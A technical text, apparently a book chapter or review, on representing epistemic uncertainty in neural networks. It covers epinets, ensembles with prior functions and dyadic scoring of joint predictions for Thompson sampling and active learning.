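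### The epistemic index

In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues give the network a second input. An epistemic neural network (ENN) consists of a function $f_\theta(x, z)$ and a reference distribution $P_Z$, from which the user draws the epistemic index $z$. Each value of $z$ selects one ordinary network. To make a joint prediction, the ENN uses the same $z$ for every input, multiplies the resulting probabilities, and only then averages over $z$:

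$$\hat{P}(y_{1:\tau} \mid x_{1:\tau}) = \int P_Z(dz) \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \text{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x_t, z)\big)_{y_t}.$$

This is the earlier average over the posterior, with $z$ in place of the unknown environment. If the output does not vary with $z$, the formula reduces to the product of the individual predictions.

An ensemble of $K$ networks is an ENN whose index is a random whole number from 1 to $K$. Say an ensemble has two members. Member 1 gives scans A and B disease probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and member 2 gives them 0.3 and 0.1. The marginal predictions are again 0.6 and 0.4.

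| Diseased scans | Member 1 | Member 2 | Ensemble | Product of marginals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Only A | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Only B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Disease in A now raises the forecast for B from 0.40 to $0.33/0.6 = 0.55$, without any further training.

An ENN can be trained by any method, and its index need not have a Bayesian meaning. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. Osband and colleagues prove that an ENN can express every such network, but that some ENNs cannot be expressed as Bayesian neural networks. For example, the model $\theta x$ predicts 0 at $x = 0$ for every value of $\theta$, so no distribution over $\theta$ makes it uncertain there. The ENN $\theta x + cz$ can be uncertain at $x = 0$ because its prediction there is $cz$, which can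 vary with the index $z$.

### Plain ensembles

The simplest way to get varied networks is to train $K$ copies on the same data from different random starting weights. Training, storage and prediction all take $K$ times the resources needed for one network, so ensembles seldom have more than ten members. The size also limits what an ensemble can represent, because observing any number of outcomes can at most identify which member is right. That is $\log K$ nats of information, or about 2.3 for ten members.

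A more serious problem is that members can agree where they have no data, because the training loss doesn't make their predictions differ there. Suppose an agent has received a reward of 0 in every state it has visited. A network that outputs 0 everywhere fits these data perfectly, and weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, favours it. All $K$ members may then predict 0 for states the agent has never seen, and their agreement can be mistaken for knowledge. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) compared several ENNs on a suite of small reinforcement-learning tasks and found that an ensemble whose members differed only in their starting weights behaved much like a single network.

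### Dropout, variational weights and Langevin sampling

Dropout, the method used in the BatchBALD experiments, switches off a random selection of units at each training step. To express uncertainty, the user also switches off random units at prediction time, and the selection of units serves as the index $z$. Training takes about as much compute as it does for one network, while prediction takes one forward pass per selection.

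But the spread of dropout predictions doesn't necessarily shrink as data accumulate. Suppose we duplicate every example in a dataset. The average loss stays the same for any weights, so training has the same solution and the predictions have the same spread, whereas a posterior would narrow. The designer can compensate by lowering the dropout rate, but then has to know how narrow the posterior should be. In the 2023 comparison, dropout also behaved much like a single network.

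Variational methods learn a distribution over the weights directly. The usual version gives each weight its own mean and standard deviation, which doubles the number of trainable values. Write $q$ for the resulting distribution over weights and $p$ for the prior. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[-\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\big] + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

which balances fit to the data against distance from the prior. With unlimited freedom in $q$, the minimum would be the exact posterior. In practice $q$ treats the weights as independent, though the data make them strongly dependent, and the result often understates the uncertainty in gaps between clusters of data.

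Langevin sampling avoids this restriction. It follows the gradient of $U(\theta)$, which is minus the logarithm of the posterior density, and adds random noise at every step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\epsilon}{2} \nabla U(\theta) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\xi$ is standard normal. The weights never settle. If the steps are small and the run is long, the weights it passes through follow the exact posterior, and the user stores some of them as an ensemble. Reaching that stage can take far more steps than ordinary training, and Osband and colleagues call the cost prohibitive for large models. They use the method as a near-exact reference on the small problems of the Neural Testbed.

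### A Bayesian last layer

Exact Bayesian calculation is practical for a linear model, and the last layer of most networks is linear. A Bayesian last layer therefore takes the rest of the network as a fixed map from an input $x$ to a list of features $\phi(x)$, and keeps a Gaussian posterior over the final weights only. With prior variance 1 and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the uncertainty about the predicted mean is

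$$\text{Var}(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Big( I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top \Big)^{-1} \phi(x).$$

This requires little more computation than one network and works with pretrained features. But it can detect that an input is new only if the input's features differ from those in the training data. Suppose all 99 training examples have features $(1, 0)$, and $\sigma^2 = 1$. An unfamiliar input with features $(0, 1)$ gets a variance of 1. The variance is 0.01 if the network instead maps the input to $(1, 0)$, and zero if it maps it to $(0, 0)$.

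Vashishtha (2026) argues in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* that this happens in reinforcement learning, where early training data contain no rewards and the features of unvisited states shrink towards zero. The features also keep changing during training, so a posterior computed from old features no longer applies. In Vashishtha's tests, an agent with a Bayesian last layer failed in all ten runs to find a reward that required twenty correct actions in a row.

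### Prior functions and bootstrapping

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed a direct remedy for ensembles that agree too readily. Each member $k$ gets a second network $p_k$ with random weights that never change, and predicts

$$f_k(x) + \beta\, p_k(x),$$

where $f_k$ is trainable and $\beta$ sets the scale of the prior function. In the earlier example with no rewards, a member can no longer fit the data by leaving $f_k$ at 0. It has to learn $f_k = -\beta p_k$ in the states visited. Far from those states, nothing in the data makes $f_k$ cancel $\beta p_k$, so the members keep different predictions.

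Bootstrapping adds further variety to the ensemble by training each member on a different random version of the data, made, for example, by leaving out a random share of the examples or adding noise to the targets.

A problem with one unknown number shows what each ingredient contributes. Let $\theta$ have a standard normal prior, and let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be observations of it with noise variance 1. Each member draws a fixed $p$ from the prior and fresh standard normal noise $\epsilon_i$ for every observation, then chooses $f$ to minimise

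$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p + f - y_i - \epsilon_i)^2 + f^2.$$

The solution is

$$p + f = \frac{p + \sum_i (y_i + \epsilon_i)}{n + 1}.$$

Across members, this prediction has mean $\sum_i y_i/(n+1)$ and variance $1/(n+1)$, exactly the posterior mean and variance. Without the prior function or without the added noise, the variance is too small:

| Observations | Exact posterior | Prior function only | Added noise only | Neither |
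|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 |

Prior functions provide the spread in an ensemble's predictions where data are absent, and bootstrapping provides most of it where data are plentiful but noisy. Results for neural networks, which aren't linear, are consistent with this. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) found in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that prior functions can greatly improve an ensemble's joint predictions, and that bootstrapping helps further when some inputs have noisier outcomes than others.

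The scale $\beta$ is hard to set. If it is too small, the members agree again, and if it is too large, training cannot cancel the prior functions even near the data. Osband and colleagues found that small scales gave the best marginal predictions, but joint predictions got worse when the scale was too small or too large. A designer who tunes $\beta$ on ordinary validation loss will therefore tend to choose too small a value.

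To handle tasks of different sizes in the 2023 comparison, agents acted at random for 100 steps, and the prior functions were then rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the data collected. This avoids tuning for each task, but 100 random steps may not reveal how large the rewards can get. If the best reward is 100, a prior with a spread of 1 gives the agent little reason to look for it.

### A test with a hole in the data

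Vashishtha trained several methods on 300 noisy points arranged in a ring and used BALD, in nats, to measure how much ten sampled networks disagreed in the empty middle. A good method should score high there and low on the ring.

| Method | Hole | Ring | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational weights | 0.07 | 0.09 | 2.1 s |
| Plain ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 | 6.9 s |
| Dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.7 s |
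| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.54 | 0.14 | 5.4 s |
| Vashishtha's method | 1.41 | 0.18 | 5.9 s |

The variational network was at least as certain in the hole as on the ring. The plain ensemble detected the hole, and its members disagreed 4.8 times as much there as on the ring, compared with 3.8 times for the ensemble with prior functions. Prior functions nearly doubled the disagreement in the hole but increased it by a larger factor on the ring.

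Vashishtha's own method puts the prior on the data instead of on the network. For each network, it adds 50 invented points with random target values across the whole square, gives random weights to the real and invented points, and trains on both. The invented points in the hole pull different networks towards different values. An agent that uses Thompson sampling needs only one such network at a time, which saves the memory and computation of an ensemble.

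However, the score of 1.41 partly reflects the chosen prior. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 between networks, close to the 1.5 that Vashishtha gave the invented targets, while the true function stays between −1 and 1. A larger $\beta$ would presumably have raised the score for prior functions too. The test shows that variational weights can miss a gap in the data altogether, but it can't show which of the other methods has the right amount of uncertainty.

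### Hypermodels and the epinet

The 2018 paper left open whether a single network could replace the ensemble. One candidate is a hypermodel, which computes the weights of a base network from the index. In the linear version, the weights for index $z$ are $a + Bz$, where $a$ is a list of average weights and $B$ is a trainable matrix. A continuous index gives infinitely many networks, so the limit of $\log K$ nats no longer applies. But $B$ has one row for each weight of the base network and one column for each dimension of the index, so an image network with 25 million weights and a 30-dimensional index needs 750 million entries. In the 2023 comparison, a linear hypermodel explored better than plain ensembles and dropout but failed on the hardest tasks.

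The epinet of Osband and colleagues varies the output instead of the weights. It is a small network that takes the index $z$ and some features $\phi(x)$ of a base network, usually its last hidden layer, and adds a correction to the base network's output:

$$f_\theta(x, z) = \underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{base}} + \underbrace{\sigma^L\big(\text{sg}[\phi(x)], z\big)}_{\text{learnable}} + \underbrace{\sigma^P\big(\text{sg}[\phi(x)], z\big)}_{\text{prior}}.$$

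The index $z$ is drawn from a multidimensional standard normal distribution. The learnable part $\sigma^L$ starts close to zero. The prior part $\sigma^P$ has fixed random weights, so before training it supplies nearly all the variation with $z$. The symbol sg marks a stopped gradient, which means that training treats the features as constants when it adjusts the epinet. Osband and colleagues found that stopping the gradient made good results on new data more reliable. The base network can also be pretrained and kept fixed.

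Each training step draws a batch of examples and a few values of $z$, computes the ordinary log loss for each value, and averages the results. Although this is a marginal loss, it produces good joint predictions for the same reason that prior functions do. For every $z$, the trainable parts have to cancel the prior part on the training data, and the differences that remain elsewhere between predictions for different values of $z$ express uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with Gaussian noise and suitably perturbed targets, the epinet's predictions approach the exact posterior as the dimension of the index grows. The one-number example above is the ensemble version of this result.

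Drawing another sample from an epinet requires only another pass through the small network, because the base network's output does not depend on $z$. When $\sigma^L$ and $\sigma^P$ are linear in $z$, the correction for one class is $v(x)^\top z$. The corrections for inputs $x$ and $x'$ then have covariance $v(x)^\top v(x')$, so the epinet represents shared uncertainty about related inputs by giving them similar vectors.

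### The comparison with large ensembles

In work published between 2021 and 2023, Osband and colleagues tested the epinet on ImageNet with a standard image network, ResNet-50. They trained 100 copies of ResNet-50 from scratch and formed ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The epinet had a 30-dimensional index, one hidden layer of 50 units and about 1.6 million trainable weights. Its prior part combined a fixed random network of the same shape with 30 small random image networks. Training the epinet took 9 passes through the data, compared with 90 for each ResNet.

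Adding the epinet barely changed classification error or marginal log loss. On sets of ten images, the ResNet with the epinet had a much lower joint log loss than the ensemble of 100, although it had fewer weights than two ensemble members. The epinet took less than half of the total computation, even though these results used 1,000 samples of $z$ per prediction. Osband and colleagues saw the same pattern on two smaller image datasets.

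Each set of ten consisted of copies of only two images, and copies of the same image always have the same label. A model therefore scores well if each sampled network is confident about its label, even if the networks disagree. Sharpening the epinet's probabilities after training improved the joint score more than the marginal scores, so some of the advantage may come from confident samples. The ranking did not change when Osband and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped the copies. One competing method, which models correlated noise in the logits, used a single network and scored close to the ensemble of 100. Its formula is a special case of the epinet.

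In the 2023 comparison, epinets also matched large ensembles in decision problems while using much less computation, but were less robust to changes in the size of the rewards.

Researchers have since attached epinets to many kinds of network. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) adds one to the last hidden layer of a language model to choose which texts people should label. *E-PINNs* (2025) adds one to networks that solve physical equations, and *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) adds one to networks that learn to generate objects in proportion to their reward. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an epinet in place of an ensemble to learn cautiously from fixed data. These papers show that epinets are easy to add to existing networks, but they are weaker evidence that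 the resulting uncertainty estimates are accurate.

The compute needed for repeated passes matters most for language models. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) criticizes common methods for running the same large model many times, and instead estimates that model's uncertainty from several smaller draft models. The estimate can be wrong if the drafts vary too little or differ systematically from the large model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a study in which researchers used an ENN to choose the data for fine-tuning a language model and matched the usual performance with half as much data.

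### Generating the missing outcomes

All these methods represent an unknown environment by varying a network. Cai and colleagues instead treat uncertainty as missing data. In a table with one row for each action and one column for each of $T$ rounds, each cell contains the outcome that the action would produce in that round. An agent that could see the full table would know which action has the highest average, so its uncertainty comes entirely from the cells it has not seen.

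As described earlier, the agent uses a sequence model to fill the empty cells one by one, then takes the action whose row has the highest average reward. The model can also take as input a description of each action, such as a news article's headline. After each round, the agent records the real outcome and discards the generated ones.

Suppose an advert has had one click from three visitors, and the model has learned to update from a flat prior. It generates a click for the fourth visitor with probability 0.4. The probability for the fifth visitor is then 0.5 after a generated click and 0.33 otherwise. Because early random outcomes influence the rest of the row, its average varies widely between repeated completions. For long rows, the averages follow $\text{Beta}(2,3)$, the exact posterior, with a standard deviation of 0.20. For the advert with 399 clicks from 998 visitors, the standard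 deviation is 0.015. Filling in the table and taking the best row is therefore a form of Thompson sampling. This requires no explicit posterior, and the model learns its prior from past tasks.

The regret bound given earlier adds a penalty for the model's excess log loss $\delta$ to the regret of exact Thompson sampling. It relies on a bound on the error in the generated tables. Under the same assumptions, with $K$ actions, the expected KL divergence between the distribution of correctly completed tables and that of the model's tables is at most $K\delta$. This limit applies to the total error, even when generation involves thousands of draws that each depend on earlier ones. It holds however the past actions were chosen, including when the agent's own choices determined which outcomes it saw.

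Cai and colleagues also show what good descriptions of the actions are worth. Let $S$ be the number of actions that still have a probability above $1/T$ of being best after the agent has read the descriptions. With an exact model, the regret per round is at most

$$\frac{K - \mathbb{E}[S]}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[S] \log K}{2T}}.$$

With 1,000 news articles and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound for exact Thompson sampling is 0.59 per round if there are no useful descriptions of the articles. It falls to 0.16 if the headlines leave ten plausible candidates on average.

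The first test used simulated tasks with ten actions. Across 500 runs, a flexible network trained on past tasks had almost as little regret as Thompson sampling with the true prior. The second test used about 11,000 articles from a Microsoft news dataset, with clicks as rewards. The sequence model combined a small language model, which processed the headline, with a summary of the article's earlier clicks.

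Cai and colleagues used the generated averages to build intervals for the click rates of 2,280 articles held out of training. These intervals contained the actual rate as often as they should, without recalibration, but intervals from an ensemble of 50 networks contained it far too rarely. The ensemble's members predicted clicks from headlines, so their disagreement measured uncertainty about the average click rate of articles with a given headline. An individual article's rate can differ from that average, and more training data would not remove the difference. The comparison therefore shows that an ensemble can measure the wrong uncertainty for the task, but it does not show that ensembles are poor at estimating the uncertainty they do measure.

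In bandit tasks with ten articles, the models that used headlines had the lowest regret, but it was only modestly lower than that of Thompson sampling with a flat prior and no headlines. Cai and colleagues suspect that this dataset understates the value of such text. Thompson sampling with a Bayesian last layer had high regret.

To limit computation, Cai and colleagues generated only 500 outcomes per action instead of filling the whole table. Choosing among ten articles still required 5,000 draws per decision. Using fewer outcomes per action increased regret, while using many more than 500 helped little.

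The method also needs many past tasks similar to the new one, ideally with a full record of outcomes for each action. Resampling can fill gaps in an incomplete record, but past data may be biased if an earlier system chose which actions to try. An agent without past data could prompt a pretrained language model to predict the outcomes, but the regret guarantee would then depend on the quality of those predictions.

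### Choosing a method

With a large pretrained network, the practical choices are a Bayesian last layer and an epinet. The last layer is simpler, but the epinet's prior part can also take the raw input, as it did on ImageNet, so it doesn't depend entirely on the pretrained network's features. For a small network with little data, an ensemble with prior functions is easier to get right than an epinet. Generating outcomes is most useful when an organisation faces many similar tasks and has kept records of them. The table shows the resources each method needs relative to one ordinary network.

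| Method | Compute | Data | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble of $K$ | $K$ times | Members may agree where data are missing | Needs $K$ varied copies |
| Dropout | One training run, several passes per prediction | Spread need not shrink with more data | Usable if its training included dropout |
| Variational weights | Twice the trainable values, several passes | May miss gaps in the data | Requires retraining |
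| Langevin sampling | Very long training, many stored copies | Best for small problems | Too costly if large |
| Bayesian last layer | Slightly more than one network | Features must distinguish new inputs | Well suited |
| Ensemble with prior functions | $K$ times, plus fixed networks | Good with little data; add bootstrapping if noise varies | Needs $K$ trainable copies |
| Linear hypermodel | Weights multiplied by the index dimension | Needs a suitable prior scale | Too costly if large |
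| Epinet | Less than two networks on ImageNet | Needs a joint test to set the prior scale | Well suited; base can stay fixed |
| Generated outcomes | One sequence model, thousands of draws per decision | Many similar past tasks with recorded outcomes | Can read descriptions of actions |

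## Testing predictions before they drive decisions

For several of these methods, ordinary validation loss is a poor way to choose settings such as the scale of a prior function. A designer needs to score joint predictions, preferably before the agent acts, because an agent that explores badly can lose a lot of reward before anyone notices.

### Scoring a joint prediction

The scoring procedure that Osband and colleagues use in *The Neural Testbed* has four steps:

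1. Draw a group of $\tau$ test inputs with their labels.
2. Draw $M$ networks from the trained agent, for instance by drawing $M$ values of the epistemic index.
3. For each network, multiply the probabilities it gives to the $\tau$ labels.
4. Average the $M$ products and take minus the logarithm.

In symbols, the loss on one group is

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p_m(y_t \mid x_t)\right),$$

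and the score is the average over many groups. In a simulation, where the true probabilities are available, subtracting their log loss turns the score into a KL divergence.

The order of operations matters. Suppose half of an agent's networks give heads a probability of 0.9 on every toss of a coin, the other half give 0.1, and ten tosses all land heads.

| Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|
| Multiply within each network, average, take the logarithm | 1.75 |
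| Average the probabilities for each toss, multiply, take the logarithm | 6.93 |
| Take the logarithm for each network, then average | 12.04 |

Only the top row scores the joint prediction. The calculation in the middle row discards the dependence between tosses. The calculation in the bottom row scores each network separately, so variety among an agent's networks doesn't improve its score.

Drawing too few networks biases the score. The average in step 4 is then a noisy estimate, and an underestimate raises the loss by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. For large $M$, the expected loss is too high by about

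$$\frac{\text{Var}(L)}{2M\,\mathbb{E}[L]^2},$$

where $L$ is the product from step 3 for a randomly drawn network. In the coin example this is $1/(2M)$. The expected loss is 12.04 with one network, 1.83 with ten and within 0.001 of the exact value with a thousand. The bias usually grows with the size of the group, because a product of many probabilities varies more between networks.

The bias always makes an agent look worse on average, but its size varies between agents. An evaluator can score an ensemble of ten exactly by averaging over all ten networks. Dropout and the epinet have too many possible networks to enumerate, so a test with few samples would favour the ensemble. Osband and colleagues drew 1,000 networks per agent.

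### The Neural Testbed

The testbed, which Osband and colleagues released in 2021 and revised in 2022, generates its own classification problems. Each problem starts with a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units, which maps a two-dimensional input to probabilities for two classes. The agent trains on between 1 and 1,000 labelled points and then predicts new labels. Three noise levels determine how predictable the labels are. Because the generator can always produce more problems, researchers can't overfit to a fixed test set.

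The table gives the average results for seven agents. The last two columns show the KL divergence from the true probabilities for one input and for ten inputs.

| Agent | Accuracy | Calibration error | One input | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational weights | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
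| Linear hypermodel | 0.793 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Accuracy, calibration error and marginal scores alone give little reason to prefer one agent to another. The ensemble with prior functions has the worst calibration error, but its joint score is 26% better than the single network's. A network that multiplies its marginals should have a joint score about ten times its marginal score, and the single network's joint score of 1.367 is close to that. The joint scores of the plain ensemble, dropout and variational weights are also close to ten times their marginal scores, so their varied networks add almost nothing to the joint prediction.

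Langevin sampling had the best joint score but took orders of magnitude more computation. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for these problems, so it is unclear how much better than 0.947 an agent could do. Prior functions helped most when there were few training points, and 100 points is already many for two-dimensional inputs. Their advantage also grew with the number of inputs in the group.

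Osband and colleagues then changed the random network that generates the data, trying seven activation functions and five widths, without retuning the agents. The joint scores ranked the agents similarly each time. The marginal rankings changed, and some pairs of generators gave opposite rankings, as one would expect when the differences in marginal score are mostly noise.

### From prediction scores to regret

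Osband and colleagues tested whether joint scores predict good decisions by building a bandit from the same kind of random network. Each action is a list of numbers, which the network turns into a probability of receiving a reward of 1. All agents choose actions by Thompson sampling, so they differ only in the networks they sample from. Across bandits with 40, 200 and 1,000 actions, agents with better joint scores had less regret, but marginal scores were not significantly related to regret.

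In 2023, *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* repeated the experiment with the epinet included. Its neural bandit had 1,000 actions, each a list of 100 numbers, and ran for 50,000 steps with 30 random seeds. The correlation between an agent's prediction error on the testbed and its regret in the bandit was

| Prediction error | Correlation with regret | 5th to 95th percentile |
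|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.01 | −0.23 to 0.21 |
| Joint, ten inputs | 0.73 | 0.65 to 0.81 |

The same agents also played bsuite, a collection of small, hand-designed reinforcement-learning tasks. Better performance again correlated with better joint scores but not with better marginal scores, and the agents differed most on the tasks that test exploration. Bsuite's rewards do not come from random networks, so the result cannot be explained only by testing the agents twice on the same kind of data.

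These correlations are weaker evidence than the narrow interval suggests. The 2023 comparison tested six types of agent, and each contributed several points to the correlation, one per seed. The interval reflects variation among runs of those six types and can't show how a seventh would behave. With only six independent points, a correlation of 0.73 would have a 95% interval from about −0.20 to 0.97.

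Three of the six types, the hypermodel, the epinet and one of the ensembles, have prior functions, unlike the single network, the plain ensemble and dropout. Anything that prior functions improve would correlate with low regret in this sample. In the testbed, Osband and colleagues also drew the ensemble's prior functions from the same distribution as the networks that generated the data, and few designers know their problem well enough to do that.

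Tuning also limits what the correlation of −0.01 shows. Osband and colleagues chose each agent's settings to minimise the marginal score plus a tenth of the joint score, which left the agents almost equal on marginal scores. A quantity that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything, so the result shows that marginal scores cannot separate agents that are already about equally accurate, not that marginal accuracy is unimportant. The 2023 comparison also retuned one setting, the weight decay, for performance in the bandit itself.

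Every agent in the neural bandit used Thompson sampling. That rule acts on one sampled network at a time, so it depends directly on how varied the networks are. Other rules might depend less on joint predictions, or might depend on different features of them. The experiments support using joint scores to screen agents for Thompson sampling, but they don't establish a general relationship between joint scores and regret.

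### Why random groups stop working

The original testbed has two-dimensional inputs, and its groups of ten random inputs often include some that are close together. Random inputs in high dimensions are almost never close together. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, use a bag of coins to illustrate the problem. Each coin has an unknown probability of heads, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each test input is a coin drawn at random from the bag.

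Suppose the bag holds 1,000 coins and the agent has seen no tosses. A group of ten draws contains the same coin twice only about 4% of the time. In all other groups the outcomes are independent, so an agent that multiplies its marginals gets the correct joint prediction, even though it would never learn from a coin's past tosses.

Testing on ten tosses of a single coin would expose this agent but miss the opposite mistake. An agent that assumes all coins share one unknown probability of heads makes perfect predictions for ten tosses of the same coin, but is useless for choosing between coins.

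Dyadic sampling avoids both problems. The evaluator draws two random inputs and then fills the group by picking one of the two at random for each of the ten places. For the bag of coins, the expected KL divergences are:

| Agent | Ten random coins | One coin repeated | Two coins repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct joint prediction | 1.93 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| Multiplies its marginals | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
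| Treats all coins as one | 2.45 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

Only the groups with two repeated coins separate all three agents.

Continuous inputs don't repeat exactly, but the same thing happens gradually. In logistic regression with random weights, the logits at two random inputs have a typical correlation of about $1/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. This is 0.7 in two dimensions and 0.1 in a hundred. Osband and colleagues compared the correct joint prediction with an uninformed forecast of 0.5 for everything. From five dimensions upwards, the correct prediction's divergence remained more than half that of the uninformed forecast, even with groups of 10,000 random inputs. With dyadic groups of ten inputs, it was half or less at every dimension they tried.

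They then extended the Neural Testbed to 100 dimensions. Tests on groups of ten random inputs no longer showed any significant difference between the agents, but dyadic groups separated them clearly, in much the same order as in the two-dimensional testbed. Prior functions still helped mainly when data were scarce relative to the dimension, so at 100 dimensions their advantage extended to much larger training sets.

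Osband and colleagues also ran the test on real data, training the agents on ten standard datasets, from 120 measurements of iris flowers to 240,000 images of digits, and on smaller subsets of each. After tuning, no agent had a significantly lower marginal loss than the single network, but dyadic losses differed widely. The agents' joint scores on the testbed had a correlation of 0.94 with their scores on the real datasets, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.99. The correlation held on each dataset separately, though it was not significant on the iris data. However, it only relates prediction scores to each other, and no agent made decisions with the real data.

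As in the ImageNet comparison, repeated images always keep the same label, which rewards agents whose sampled networks are each confident.

Dyadic sampling also misses some mistakes. Suppose three coins each always land on the same side, and the number that land heads is always even. Any two of them are independent, but two together determine the third. An agent that treats them as three unrelated fixed coins gets a perfect dyadic score despite missing this dependence. This cannot happen if the unknown function is a Gaussian process, because the means and the covariances of pairs then determine the whole distribution. Osband and colleagues call dyadic sampling a heuristic and acknowledge that some agents could score well on it but still make poor joint predictions for larger sets of inputs.

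### The objection from Wang, Sun and Grosse

In *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) gave two reasons for objecting to joint log loss. The first was that marginal scores almost entirely determined the joint scores in their regression experiments, which used random groups of five inputs. The second was that random inputs are nearly independent.

Suppose five Gaussian outcomes each have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. Ignoring the correlations lowers a model's expected joint log score by 0.04 nats. Getting the correlations right but doubling every standard deviation lowers it by 1.59 nats, so the joint score here mostly measures errors in the standard deviations. If the pairwise correlation were 0.8, ignoring it would lower the score by 2.50 nats.

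Wang and colleagues therefore proposed to test the correlations separately. For synthetic data, they compute the metacorrelation, which is the correlation between the model's estimates of the correlations and the true values. For real data, they use the cross-normalised likelihood. It takes the means $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ from a reference model and only the correlation matrix $C$ from the model under test:

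$$\log \mathcal{N}\big(y \,\big|\, \mu_{\text{ref}},\; \text{diag}(\sigma_{\text{ref}})\, C\, \text{diag}(\sigma_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

They apply it to groups of five inputs that are strongly correlated under the reference model. Each model serves as the reference in turn, so that the choice doesn't favour any of them.

They also checked these scores on a task where one model chose which points to label, to improve predictions at known test inputs, and a separate, fixed model made the predictions. The choosing model's metacorrelation correlated at 0.76 with the final accuracy. When the models instead chose points by their own marginal variances, the accuracy of those variances had no visible relation to the result. This supports the main claim of the Neural Testbed with a different task, different models and a different score.

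The two tests give different results for plain ensembles, however. On eight real regression datasets, an ensemble of 100 networks ranked close to the best method, a slow but accurate sampler, and far ahead of dropout and variational weights. On the Neural Testbed, the plain ensemble did no better than dropout. Part of the difference may come from the data, since the regression models had more training points than the small sets on which prior functions matter most. Part may also come from the score. A metacorrelation doesn't measure the size of the uncertainty, so an ensemble with the right pattern of spread but a tenth of the correct size would get a perfect score, even though an agent using it to explore would stop exploring far too early.

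Osband and colleagues answer the objection by noting that in two dimensions, random groups of ten do separate agents with equal marginal scores, so the joint score adds information. They accept that random groups fail in high dimensions, and use dyadic sampling to fix this. Both sides therefore test on inputs with strongly dependent outcomes, but they differ on whether to remove the marginal errors from the score. Removing them shows why a model fails, but keeping them is safer when choosing an agent, because an agent with perfect correlations and wrong means will still choose badly. A designer can keep them and report the marginal score next to the joint one. Dyadic log loss also works for classification, whereas the cross-normalised likelihood requires Gaussian predictions.

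### Later evidence

Researchers outside the original group have since used the dyadic test. In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of prior function for epinets: a simple linear one, one built from random waves, and one pretrained on synthetic functions. On synthetic test functions with up to 64 input dimensions, the three versions had similar marginal losses, but the linear version had the worst dyadic loss and the pretrained version did consistently well.

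The epinets then searched 46,000 molecules for strong inhibitors of EGFR, a protein that cancer drugs target. In each of 50 rounds, they chose 25 molecules to test. The table gives the average potency of the ten best molecules found, as a fraction of the highest potency in the collection, over 20 seeds.

| Method | Potency of the best ten |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.830 |
| Single network, greedy | 0.869 |
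| Epinet, linear prior | 0.897 |
| Epinet, random waves | 0.904 |
| Epinet, pretrained prior | 0.913 |

The epinets in the table chose the batch with the highest expected maximum, the same criterion the film recommender should have used to choose its pair. Their ranking was the same when they instead maximised the probability that the batch contained the best molecule. These results extend the link between joint scores and decisions beyond Thompson sampling. But the comparison covers only three variants, and Wang-Henderson and colleagues pretrained the best one on functions similar to those they used to label about 33,000 synthetic molecules in the collection. On a second collection, of 50,000 real compounds, the search got worse when they cut the number of sampled networks from 5,000 to 10, so too few samples can harm the decisions as well as the score.

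*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) also used dyadic loss for tuning, to choose learning rates for models that predict which of two answers people prefer. After 40,000 comparisons, an epistemic network and a conventional one had similar marginal losses, but the epistemic network's dyadic loss was much lower.

The most important limitation of a joint score is that it tests only the current networks. A real agent retrains after each batch of data, and retraining may not change its forecasts in the way its joint prediction implies. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, November 2026) calls an agent coherent if its current forecast equals the average of the forecasts it expects to make after an update.

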